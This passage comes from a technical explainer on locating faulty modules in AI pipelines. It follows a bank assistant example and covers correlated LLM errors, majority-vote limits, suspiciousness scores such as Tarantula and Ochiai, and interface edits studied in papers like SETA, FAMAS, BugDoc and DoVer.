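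Both studies used simulated driving and software that is now several years old. Later researchers have added other kinds of information to the cross-checks. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) uses a map of which modules depend on which, and its developers ran it on automated shuttles. When they injected a fault into the system that locates the vehicle, the framework immediately put the dependent perception group into an "ignore" state, meaning that something the group depends on is in error. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what a robot's perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make faults easier to tell apart. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses embeddings,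 the lists of numbers in which a learned model represents what it perceives, to check rules about behaviour over time.

### Good modules that misjudge

The ring in the bank's assistant depends on good modules always judging correctly, and a language model may not. Suppose R is the only faulty module and has fetched last year's page. M would calculate correctly from any page, but it does not detect that this one is out of date, so it passes R. R, being faulty, then wrongly fails C. The syndrome is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the table identifies C as faulty, which is wrong even though there was only one fault and κ was 1.

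The engineer could count M's misjudgement as a fault in M. The theorem then still holds, but there are now two faults, and the ring can identify only one. M may be very good at setting up calculations and poor at recognising old documents, so the bank has to measure the two abilities separately.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The theorem holds for any κ faulty modules, even if they all pass each other, so it does not require faults to be independent. Independence matters when the bank decides how large κ needs to be. If each of the four modules has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, two or more are faulty in about one case in 1,700. If M and C share a defect, so that they are always faulty together, two or more are faulty in at least one case in 100.

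Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

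When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Buying models from different companies does not fully solve this, because more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

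Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even careful people might choose the same one. But the cause of a shared error matters little for fault-finding, because a checker that makes the same error will miss it.

Other studies found the same pattern on different questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of about 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

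### Majority votes and model judges

A common way to deal with an unreliable checker is to use several and take a majority vote. If nine checkers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) stresses that the checkers' errors must be independent, not just their outputs.

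Real panels fall between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated votes are worth,

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. As *N* grows, *N*ₑ approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits even an enormous panel to the value of 2.5 independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the panel's average, which stops shrinking towards zero once errors are correlated.

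More voters therefore cannot remove every error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a case in which a hidden score determines whether each model errs, and the scores of any two models have correlation *r*. If each model is right with probability α, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √*r*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, the panel is still wrong about 12% of the time.

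Measurements on real models are also discouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models acting as judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers.

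In the study on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select it. Weaker models on the panel may explain part of the shortfall. The comparison also favours the single model somewhat, because an operator can identify the best one only by testing all of them on questions with known answers.

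Voting can work despite correlated errors if the wrong answers are scattered. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that the correct answer to an open-ended problem may get the most votes even when fewer than half the attempts are right. Voting is less likely to help with the student's transfer fee, because models that take the rate from the wrong row are likely to agree on €30.

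A single judge has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

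C's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it can check M for the bank. Suppose C is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of M, and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers. It would repeat only 3.3% of M's mistakes. But if C is wrong on half of the questions that M gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer as M 60% of the time when both are wrong, it repeats 30% of M's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, using questions with known answers. The same advice applies to a language model that reads the trace of a failed run and names the faulty step.

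The bank can also choose checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way as M. For example, a short program could compare the date on R's page with the bank's register of current policies. It would catch last year's page without reading the fee table, which M and C might misread.

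## Ranking modules by statistics over many runs

The engineer can learn little from one failed run if M fails only occasionally or if her checks are unreliable. But the bank's assistant answers many questions, many of them correctly, so she can collect the traces, sort them into failed and passed runs, and look for whatever is more common in the failed ones. Programmers call this spectrum-based fault localisation. The spectrum is a table showing which parts of a program each run used, where a part may be a line of code, a module or a single neuron.

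### Scores from execution records

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a small program that calculates a fee. One line charges 20% of the amount instead of 10%. Two of five tests fail, and only those two run the faulty line. Several other lines, including the one that returns the fee, run in all five tests.

A suspiciousness score turns such counts into a ranking. Suppose there are *F* failed runs and *P* passed runs, and a part ran in *f* of the failed runs and *p* of the passed ones. Two widely used scores are

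- Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)
- Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Tarantula and Ochiai scores both range from 0 to 1. Tarantula compares the share of failed runs that used the part with the share of passed runs that used it. Ochiai is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of failed runs that used the part, *f*/*F*, and the share of the part's runs that failed, *f*/(*f* + *p*). In the fee program, the faulty line scores 1.00 on both. Lines that run in every test score 0.50 on Tarantula.

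In the bank's assistant, R, M, T and C all run every time. If 8 of 20 runs fail, each module will have taken part in all 8 failed runs and all 12 passed runs. Every module therefore has a Tarantula score of 0.50 and an Ochiai score of 0.63, and more runs would not break the tie.

The same thing happens in ordinary code when a fault changes a value but not the order in which the lines run. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 809 real bugs of this sort from Python projects. In 185 of the programs, the faulty line was tied with at least half of the lines the tests ran. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in only 2.2% of those programs.

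### Scores from broken checks

The remedy is to record whether a module broke its check instead of whether it ran. The formulas stay the same, but *f* and *p* now count the failed and passed runs in which the module broke its check.

Suppose the engineer has 20 traces from the bank, of which 8 failed and 12 passed, and one check for each module. R must send the policy page that the bank's register lists as current. M must quote the row it took the rate from. T's result must match an independent recalculation. C must reach the same verdict when the passages arrive in a different order. T passes its check in every trace, so both formulas give 0/0 and she sets its score to zero. The other results are as follows.

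| Module | Broke its check in failed runs (of 8) | Broke its check in passed runs (of 12) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| M | 8 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Tarantula ranks C first, while Ochiai ranks R first. C broke its check in two of the eight failed runs and in no passed run. Tarantula therefore gives C the maximum score, as it would if C had broken its check in all eight. Ochiai gives C a lower score because C did not break its check in the other six failed runs.

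M broke its check in every failed run, but also in three quarters of the passed ones, because it often leaves out the quotation and still calculates correctly. R broke its check in three passed runs, all for customers with standard accounts. The rate for those accounts has not changed, so the old page still gave the correct rate.

If there is only one fault, it should be present in most of the failures, and Ochiai is the more sensible guide. But there may be two faults. If C broke its check in exactly the two failed runs where R did not, R may have caused six failures and C the other two. The engineer cannot tell from the counts whether C broke its check in those two runs, and so has to go back to the traces.

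She should also consider how easily chance could produce these counts. Even if C's two violations were unrelated to the failures, both would fall in failed runs about 15% of the time. Chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as R's about 4% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as M's about 19% of the time. One more violation by C, in a passed run, would lower its Tarantula score from 1.00 to 0.75, the same as R's.

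Yang and colleagues tested whether records of broken checks locate faults better than execution records. Their system, SemLoc, has a language model write three or four checks for each function, such as "this value must not be positive". SemLoc then runs the tests, records which checks each test breaks, and applies Ochiai to those records. In the 185 programs with many ties, SemLoc ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of cases, compared with 2.2% for execution records and 7.0% for checks from Daikon, a program that infers regularities from passed runs. Daikon can generalise only from what the program did in those runs, whereas the language model is also given the failing tests and can write checks based on what the program should do.

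Of the checks that failing tests broke, 51.9% described the intended behaviour wrongly. In one function, 17 failing tests broke a check that merely repeated the faulty formula, while 9 broke a correct one. The counts alone could not show which check was right. SemLoc works on lines of ordinary code, so its results show that broken checks can distinguish between parts that always run, but not how well they would do this in language models.

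### Consistency scores for several neural networks

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) applies a similar method to systems made of several neural networks. SETA runs the system on each input twice, once unchanged and once after a disturbance such as simulated fog. It records which modules ran and what they produced, then aligns the two traces module by module.

For each module, the tester writes metamorphic relations between the two outputs. An object detector may miss some objects in the fog, for example, but it must not report new ones. The boxes it draws around the remaining objects must also overlap the originals by more than 90% of the area they cover together. A module passes only if it satisfies all of its relations.

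The failure contribution score of module *i* is

FC*ᵢ* = (failed tests in which module *i* broke a relation) / (all failed tests).

SETA then divides each score by the sum of the scores, so that the results should add up to 1.

A test counts as failed if any module broke a relation. The tester therefore doesn't have to judge the system's final output, but no module can break a relation in a passed test. As a result, Tarantula would give 1.00 to every module that ever broke one. Ochiai would equal √FC*ᵢ*, which ranks the modules in the same order as FC*ᵢ*. The ranking depends only on how often each module breaks its own relations, so a module with an overly strict check can easily come first. This scoring would give M 0.61, R 0.32 and C 0.07 on the bank's 20 runs, because M left out the quotation 17 times.

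The main test case was a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. Its detector finds objects beside the track and sends some of them to one of five classifiers, one of which reads the limit on a speed sign. Chowdhury and D'Souza added simulated weather, blur and noise to pictures of railway scenes. Only two of the five classifiers ran in the experiment. In the published results, the detector had the highest score under all ten disturbances. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the classifier that reads main signals.

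These figures do not add up to 1 for any disturbance (the total is 0.25 for one kind of noise and 1.05 for changes in brightness), so they may be the scores before the final division. The detector may also rank first partly because its test was stricter. It had to satisfy several relations, while a classifier only had to keep the same label.

The other main experiment used three image classifiers that vote on what a picture shows. SETA estimated each classifier's accuracy from how often its answer stayed the same after a disturbance.

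| Classifier | Accuracy estimated by SETA | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

All three estimates were too high, but by no more than two percentage points. Chowdhury and D'Souza used them to identify the custom network as the weakest, although VGG16 was slightly less accurate. The gap between those two was too small to matter much. The experiment also provides little evidence about how errors spread, because none of the classifiers receives another's output.

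The two experiments measured which modules changed their output most when the pictures got worse. They don't show whether SETA can find a faulty module. Testing that would have required planting a fault in a known module and checking whether it ranked first. A classifier that always reads a 40 sign as 70 would pass every test, because it gives the same answer in sunshine and in fog. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlational and present SETA as a proof of concept.

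### Agents that take different steps in each run

Execution records become useful again when a system chooses its own steps. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents take turns working on a task, and one run may include a web search that another leaves out. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to find the action that made a task fail.

The FAMAS method repeats the failed task 20 times. A language model condenses each log into a list of entries, each with an agent, an action and the resulting state. It then groups entries with the same meaning, so that the same action worded differently is not counted as two. FAMAS scores every entry from the original failed run and selects the one with the highest score.

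The score starts from a formula called Kulczynski2, which is the ordinary average of the two shares that Ochiai combines. FAMAS raises it if the entry makes up a large part of its agent's activity, or if it occurs in many of the runs in which that agent takes part. It also multiplies the score by

1 + log₁/λ(*n*),

where 1/λ is the base of the logarithm, *n* is the number of times the entry occurs in the failed run, and λ is 0.9. The idea is that an agent that is stuck often tries the same thing again. The effect is large, because an entry that occurs twice has its score multiplied by about 7.6. To offset this a little, repeated occurrences count for less when FAMAS adds up the failed and passed runs.

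Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed runs. Three human experts had agreed on the agent and the action responsible for each failure. The table shows how often each method ranked the responsible agent or action first.

| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.61% | 29.35% |
| Ochiai | 54.35% | 21.74% |
| Kulczynski2 | 54.35% | 21.20% |
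| Random choice | 23.71% | 14.36% |
| Tarantula | 2.72% | 2.17% |

The extra factors helped mainly with identifying the faulty action. Most of that gain came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with long logs, where accuracy on actions rose from 24.14% with plain Kulczynski2 to 41.38%. On the automatically generated systems, it rose only from 19.84% to 23.81%. Overall, FAMAS still picked the wrong action in about seven out of ten failures.

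Tarantula did worse than random choice because Ge and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a miss. Tarantula gives 1.00 to every action that never appears in a successful run, however rare the action is, which probably left many actions tied for first. This scoring rule also explains C's high score in the bank example.

The method needs some of the repeated runs to succeed. If all of them fail, Ochiai and Kulczynski2 rank actions only by the number of runs in which they occur. The method also looks for actions that tend to recur, so a mistake that an agent makes only once is hard to find. It is also slow, with one diagnosis taking 105 minutes on average and between 38 and 248 minutes overall. Ge and colleagues had to rebuild the systems from the descriptions in the benchmark, so the repeated runs may differ somewhat from the originals. An engineer at the bank would not have this problem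 if the model behind her assistant were still available.

### The choice of formula and the number of runs

Kanwal and colleagues made a much larger comparison of formulas, using robots instead of software agents. The robots were controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. VoxelSBFL divides the space around the robot into small cubes, or voxels, and treats a visit to a cube like the execution of a line of code. It uses earlier runs to score how suspicious each cube is. The risk of a new run is the rank of the most suspicious cube the robot's gripper passes through.

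They applied 34 formulas to 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, with four models. They scored each formula by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Harmonic Mean and Rogot2 tied for the highest score, 0.704. Tarantula scored 0.655 and Ochiai only 0.471, although Ochiai had done far better than Tarantula at finding agents' mistakes.

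A likely reason is that every run crosses some of the same cubes, such as those near the starting position. Most of these runs failed. If two thirds of runs fail, a cube that every run crosses has an Ochiai score of 0.82. A cube that half of the failed runs and none of the successful ones cross scores only 0.71, though it is far more informative. In the bank's 20 runs, a useless check that every run breaks would also score 0.63, higher than C's 0.50.

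Tarantula has more trouble with rare events. With the smallest cubes, many of which few runs visited, its result fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, depending on the model. With cubes five times as wide, it rose to between 0.69 and 0.76 and was the best formula for three of the four models. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that larger cubes combine evidence from more runs and so give more stable counts. The bank's equivalent of a larger cube would be a broader check. More runs would fail it, but each failure would give less information about what went wrong.

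Harmonic Mean also did better with more training runs. It averaged about 0.55 with 10 runs, hardly better than guessing, and improved with each increase, reaching 0.65 with 200. Half of those runs were failures, so a system that rarely fails would need far more traffic to supply as many failures. The scores depended on the task too. When Kanwal and colleagues used the same cubes to judge attempts to move one object near another, Harmonic Mean fell from 0.704 to 0.572. Suspiciousness scores from questions about transfers may likewise not apply to questions about card fees.

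VoxelSBFL predicts failures, but nobody knows which cube, if any, is faulty. Kanwal and colleagues point out that a highly ranked region may be where the robot loses its grip, where an earlier mistake becomes visible, or where the robot is trying to recover, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

### Upstream faults that raise downstream scores

In the bank's assistant, a similar problem can rank a sound module above the faulty one. Suppose the engineer replaces M's quotation check with one that seems better, requiring the rate in M's message to be the rate the customer should pay. R still sends last year's page in 6 failed and 3 passed runs. M follows the page every time and uses 1.5%, which is correct for the three customers with standard accounts but breaks the new check for the six with student accounts, who should pay 1%.

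M has now broken its check in 6 failed runs and no passed ones. Both formulas rank it above R, with a Tarantula score of 1.00 against 0.75 and an Ochiai score of 0.87 against 0.71, although M works correctly. The old page causes both M's violations and the wrong answers, so the two occur together, which statisticians call confounding. Collecting 20,000 runs instead of 20 would only make the engineer more confident in the incorrect ranking.

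Yang and colleagues give an example from ordinary code. A function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities adds the largest number to each entry when it should subtract it. The result is still correct for small numbers, but numbers in the thousands cause an overflow. A check at the faulty line fails in all four tests, two of which give the right result, so its Ochiai score is 0.71. A check on the final output fails only in the two failed tests and scores 1.00. The symptom scores higher than the cause because the faulty line does not always produce a wrong result.

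SETA's counts include some of this confounding. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the speed-sign classifier does not run. SETA compares this with the clear picture, where the classifier did run, and adds a point to the classifier's suspiciousness score, even though the classifier never received the foggy sign.

The engineer can reduce the problem by judging each module only on the input it received. If M's check requires the rate to follow from the page that R sent, M passes in all nine runs with the old page. This is harder than it sounds, because a person or a program has to read the page and decide which rate follows from it.

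Another option is to compare only runs in which the upstream module passed its check. R sent the current page in 2 failed and 9 passed runs. M did not break its new check in any of them, so there is no longer any reason to suspect M. If the engineer instead compares only runs in which M passed, there are 2 failed and 12 passed runs. R broke its check in none of those failed runs and in three of the passed ones, so R no longer looks faulty. The counts do not show which comparison is right. She can choose between them only because she knows that R sends its pages to M.

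This adjustment works only for causes she has recorded. A long, confusing question might cause R to fetch the wrong page and M to misread the customer's account type. Unless she sorts the runs by question difficulty, both modules will look worse whenever either fails. R's check may also miss some bad pages, leaving some of R's faults among the runs she treats as clean.

SemLoc uses an experiment to deal with confounding. It has a language model rewrite the suspect line and then reruns the tests. For 68.4% of its first choices, the rewritten line made every test pass, and 93.6% of those choices were correct. The experiment hardly improved the ranking. SemLoc put the faulty line first in 81.4% of programs, compared with 82.0% for a language model that received the same information in a single question. The experiment's main benefit was to show which answers a programmer could trust. An engineer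 cannot rewrite a single line of M but can make an interface edit instead.

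## Editing the messages between modules and running again

An interface edit can show which module is at fault. The engineer corrects one message in a recorded run, reruns the later modules on the corrected version, and checks whether the failure disappears. Counting violations could not identify the module in the bank's traces, because the old policy page caused both M's violations and the wrong fees.

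### What a corrected message shows

If replacing last year's page with the current one changes the fee from €30 to €20, the old page was a cause of the failure, in the sense that the failure would not have happened without it. C also reads R's passages, so the engineer has to replace the page in both M's and C's inputs. If she changes only M's copy, C may change the fee back to €30, and she might wrongly conclude that R was not at fault.

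Correcting a message can fix the final answer without showing where the error began. If she changes the rate in M's message from 1.5% to 1%, T will compute €20 whether M misread the current page or correctly followed the old one, because the error passes through M's message in both cases. In the extreme case, she could change C's final answer to €20, which would always "repair" the run but would not help locate the fault.

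She should therefore change a message only to what the module ought to have produced from the input it received. If M received the old page and calculated correctly from it, she should leave M's output alone and suspect R. The edit also must not do another module's work. If M misread the current page, adding the note "student accounts pay 1%" to R's passages would probably correct the fee even though R was working properly.

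### Human corrections in a captioning system

For many modules, nobody has a program that can supply the corrected message. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid people to write the corrections. They studied a system that describes photographs using three learned modules. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without seeing the picture. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and picks the best one.

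Online workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 images, and 57.8% of the captions satisfied a majority of their raters. In other tasks, workers corrected the modules' outputs. For the detector, they added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly, without seeing the image. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. Nushi and colleagues fed each set of corrections back into the system, ran the remaining modules and had workers rate the new captions.

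| Corrected module | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The experiment showed that improving the reranker would help more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. It did not require building a better version of either module.

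Workers could correct some modules more fully than others. They could add words to the detector's list, but they could only delete the language model's captions, and they checked only those that reached the reranker's top ten. A language model that wrote better captions might have gained far more than 3%. The reranker also had an advantage because it comes last, so no later module could spoil its corrections. Even so, for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so no reranker could have helped.

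Nushi and colleagues describe three obstacles to assigning blame in such a system. One is that quality is a matter of degree. A caption can be accurate but vague, and every module may be only partly right. Correcting the language model raised the average language score from 4.51 to 4.63 out of 5, but few captions became satisfactory, because most of those with bad language had other problems too. An engineer who records only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" misses such improvements.

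Another obstacle is that several modules can contribute to the same error. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Correcting any one of the three might have removed the blender, so an edit that fixes the caption does not prove that the other modules worked correctly.

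The third obstacle is that a correction can make the final output worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead. Across all 1,000 images, correcting the detector's activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of 7 images. Correcting only its objects raised the share to 69.1%, which was 11 images more than correcting both. These differences are small, but they show that an edit can fail to help even when the original message was wrong.

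### Dividing a gain between two faults

Testing one module at a time can miss a fault. Suppose the engineer edits a large set of the bank's recorded runs and finds that correcting R's messages alone does not raise the share of right answers, correcting M's alone raises it by 0.05, and correcting both raises it by 0.30.

This could happen if R sends the old page in 25% of runs, and M would have misread the current page each time. In another 5%, R sends the current page and M misreads it. Correcting R alone then fixes none of these runs, because M still misreads the current page. To correct both, the engineer has to correct R first, rerun M, and then correct M's new message. Nushi and colleagues used the same order, so that each correction took account of the earlier ones.

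The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint gain among those who contributed to it. It averages what each module adds over every order in which the engineer could make the corrections. With two modules there are two orders. If *v* is the gain from correcting the modules in brackets, the shares are

- R: ½ × *v*(R) + ½ × [*v*(R, M) − *v*(M)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125
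- M: ½ × *v*(M) + ½ × [*v*(R, M) − *v*(R)] = ½ × 0.05 + ½ × (0.30 − 0) = 0.175

The shares add up to 0.30. They show that R matters, which the single edits did not show. But they do not predict the gain from a repair, since R's share is 0.125 and repairing R alone would gain nothing. If the bank can make only one repair, it should repair M.

The work doubles with each extra module, since the engineer needs a result for every combination of corrected and uncorrected modules. The captioning system's three modules have eight combinations, and the table above covers five of them. The gains from correcting each module alone add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. Either the modules' faults seldom depended on one another, or their joint effects largely cancelled out across the 1,000 images.

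### Finding the harmful part of a controller's behaviour

Edits can also narrow a fault down to part of what a learned module does. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a small neural network that drives a simulated car. The network sets the engine's force based on the car's position and velocity. The car has to climb out of a valley in fewer than 110 time steps, but its engine is too weak to go straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. With this network driving, the car did not reach the top in time.

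Lu and colleagues treated the network as a black box and described its behaviour in a table. They divided the positions and velocities into 252 cells and the forces into 20 levels, and recorded which level the network chose in each cell. They then tried random tables in a simulator until one got the car up the hill. Finally, they moved the entries of the successful table back towards the network's choices, one step at a time, keeping each step only if the car still reached the top.

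The remaining differences are meant to be an "actual cause" as defined by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of facts is an actual cause if changing them all would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not have. In the repair that Lu and colleagues describe in most detail, 153 of the 252 cells still differed from the network's choices. This set cannot be minimal, although they give a proof that the method finds a minimal one. The car has fewer than 110 steps, so it can visit at most 110 cells, and at least 43 of the changes had no effect on the run.

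If no random table works, the method estimates how rare successful tables are. To conclude with 95% confidence that at most one table in 1,000 would succeed, the engineer needs

*N* = (1/0.001 − 1) × 1.96² ≈ 3,838

failures in a row. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the controller alone did not cause the failure. They also acknowledge the weakness of this argument, which is that a tiny fraction of an enormous number of tables can still contain many successful ones.

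Every trial in this search replaces the whole controller, but only in the simulator. The final repair replaces it in the system. The simulator also has to be deterministic, so the same table always gives the same result. Moving one table back towards the original took 83 minutes even with the faster of two search methods, and the resulting repair covers only one starting position.

A table of 252 cells cannot list everything M might read, but the engineer can apply the same idea to a single message. She can give M a simplified policy page that it reads correctly, then restore the original's features one by one until the mistake returns. If it returns when she adds the second row of rates, she has learned something about the fault without replacing M. With white-box access, she could make similar edits to the numbers inside the model.

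### Changing one setting at a time

*BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) applies a similar search to the settings of a data-processing pipeline. Its Shortcut algorithm starts with a failed run and a successful run that have no settings in common. It copies the settings of the successful run into the failed one, one at a time, and keeps each change if the pipeline still fails. If the pipeline succeeds, the algorithm restores the old setting and treats it as part of the suspected cause.

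In one example, a pipeline trains a model to classify data, and any score below 0.6 counts as a failure. The successful run used the Digits dataset, a decision tree and version 1.0 of a software library.

| Run | Data | Learning method | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original failure | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change the data | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
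| Change the method | Digits | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Change the library | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Only the last change makes the pipeline succeed, so the algorithm identifies version 2.0 of the library as the cause. It needs one run per setting, whereas the number of runs needed to try every combination grows exponentially with the number of settings. However, if different combinations of settings can cause the failure, a change may replace one cause with another, and the algorithm may then report only part of the second. BugDoc reduces this risk by repeating the search with several successful runs.

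In *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020), the same researchers, Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, had also used decision trees on this example to look for combinations of settings that always fail. The first tree identified gradient boosting as the cause, because the only failed run had used it. New runs with gradient boosting then failed with version 2.0 of the library but succeeded with version 1.0. The program built a new tree, which identified version 2.0 as the cause, and two further runs with that version also failed.

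Changing the library version or the learning method replaces a part, so both are swap tests. In this example, changing the data or any setting that takes effect during training also replaces a part, because the pipeline trains a new model. In a finished system such as the bank's assistant, by contrast, a new question is only a test input. A setting that applies while the system runs, such as the number of passages R returns, is harder to classify. Changing it does not replace R, but it is not an interface edit either, because it alters R's behaviour on every question.

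The engineer can still use the Shortcut algorithm on questions. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong fee for a student sending €2,000 and the right fee for a standard customer sending €500. She changes the student's amount to €500, and the fee is still wrong. She then changes the account type to standard, and the fee is right. The failure depends on the student account, but the cause could be either an old page from R or a misread row in M.

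Lourenço and colleagues use "root cause" to mean settings under which the pipeline always fails. They note that removing one such cause may not make the pipeline succeed, because another may remain. An interface edit instead tests whether correcting the suspected error makes the failure go away. Their method, BugDoc, also assumes that the same settings always give the same result, and offers no guarantee for intermittent failures.

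### Automatic edits in multi-agent systems

A multi-agent system can exchange dozens of messages in one run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which ones to edit. The model first divides the record of a failed run into trials, each of which starts when the agents make a new plan. For each trial, it identifies a suspected step and agent, with a reason. It then writes an edit, which is either a new plan or a new instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. DoVer restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue.

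Ma and colleagues tested each edit in three runs. If at least two runs succeeded, they counted the hypothesis about the fault as validated. If not, a language model judged whether the agents had carried out the edit and how much closer they had come to solving the task. If the agents had carried out the edit in at least two runs, the hypothesis counted as partly validated when they made more than 20% additional progress and as refuted when they did not. All other cases counted as inconclusive.

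| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | | | | |

The first three sets are mostly web research tasks for Magentic-One. GSMPlus contains mathematics problems, which Ma and colleagues gave to agents built with different software. On the mixed GAIA tasks, they also tried, for comparison, two methods in which a model criticises the final answer and the system revises it. Neither method repaired any of the 26 failures.

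Many verdicts were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edited instructions. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues then added the missing tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits solved three formerly inconclusive cases. However, these fixes required changing part of the system.

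The refuted cases are informative when the edit matches the hypothesis. In a task about train timetables, DoVer's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit instructed the agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, and the task failed again. A badly written edit, however, can fail even when the hypothesis identifies the right step.

An edit can make the task succeed without locating the fault. A new plan may avoid a faulty agent, or a clearer instruction may compensate for the agent's weakness. Ma and colleagues judge DoVer by whether the task succeeds, not by whether it identifies the same faulty step as a human expert. That makes sense if the aim is to rescue failed tasks, but an engineer who wants to know what to repair still has to examine what the edit changed.

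### Repairs that happen by chance

Some edited runs may succeed only because the agents happened to make better choices the second time. If a replay has a 30% chance of success with or without the edit, at least two of three runs will succeed 21.6% of the time, and DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated. Using three runs makes a single lucky success matter less, but it does not show how often the system would have succeeded without the edit. The main results do not include unedited replays from the same points.

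Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, raise this objection to methods that rerun the whole task. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems and found that restarting the task, with up to three attempts and no advice, repaired 6.90% of them. Feedback did no better. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%.

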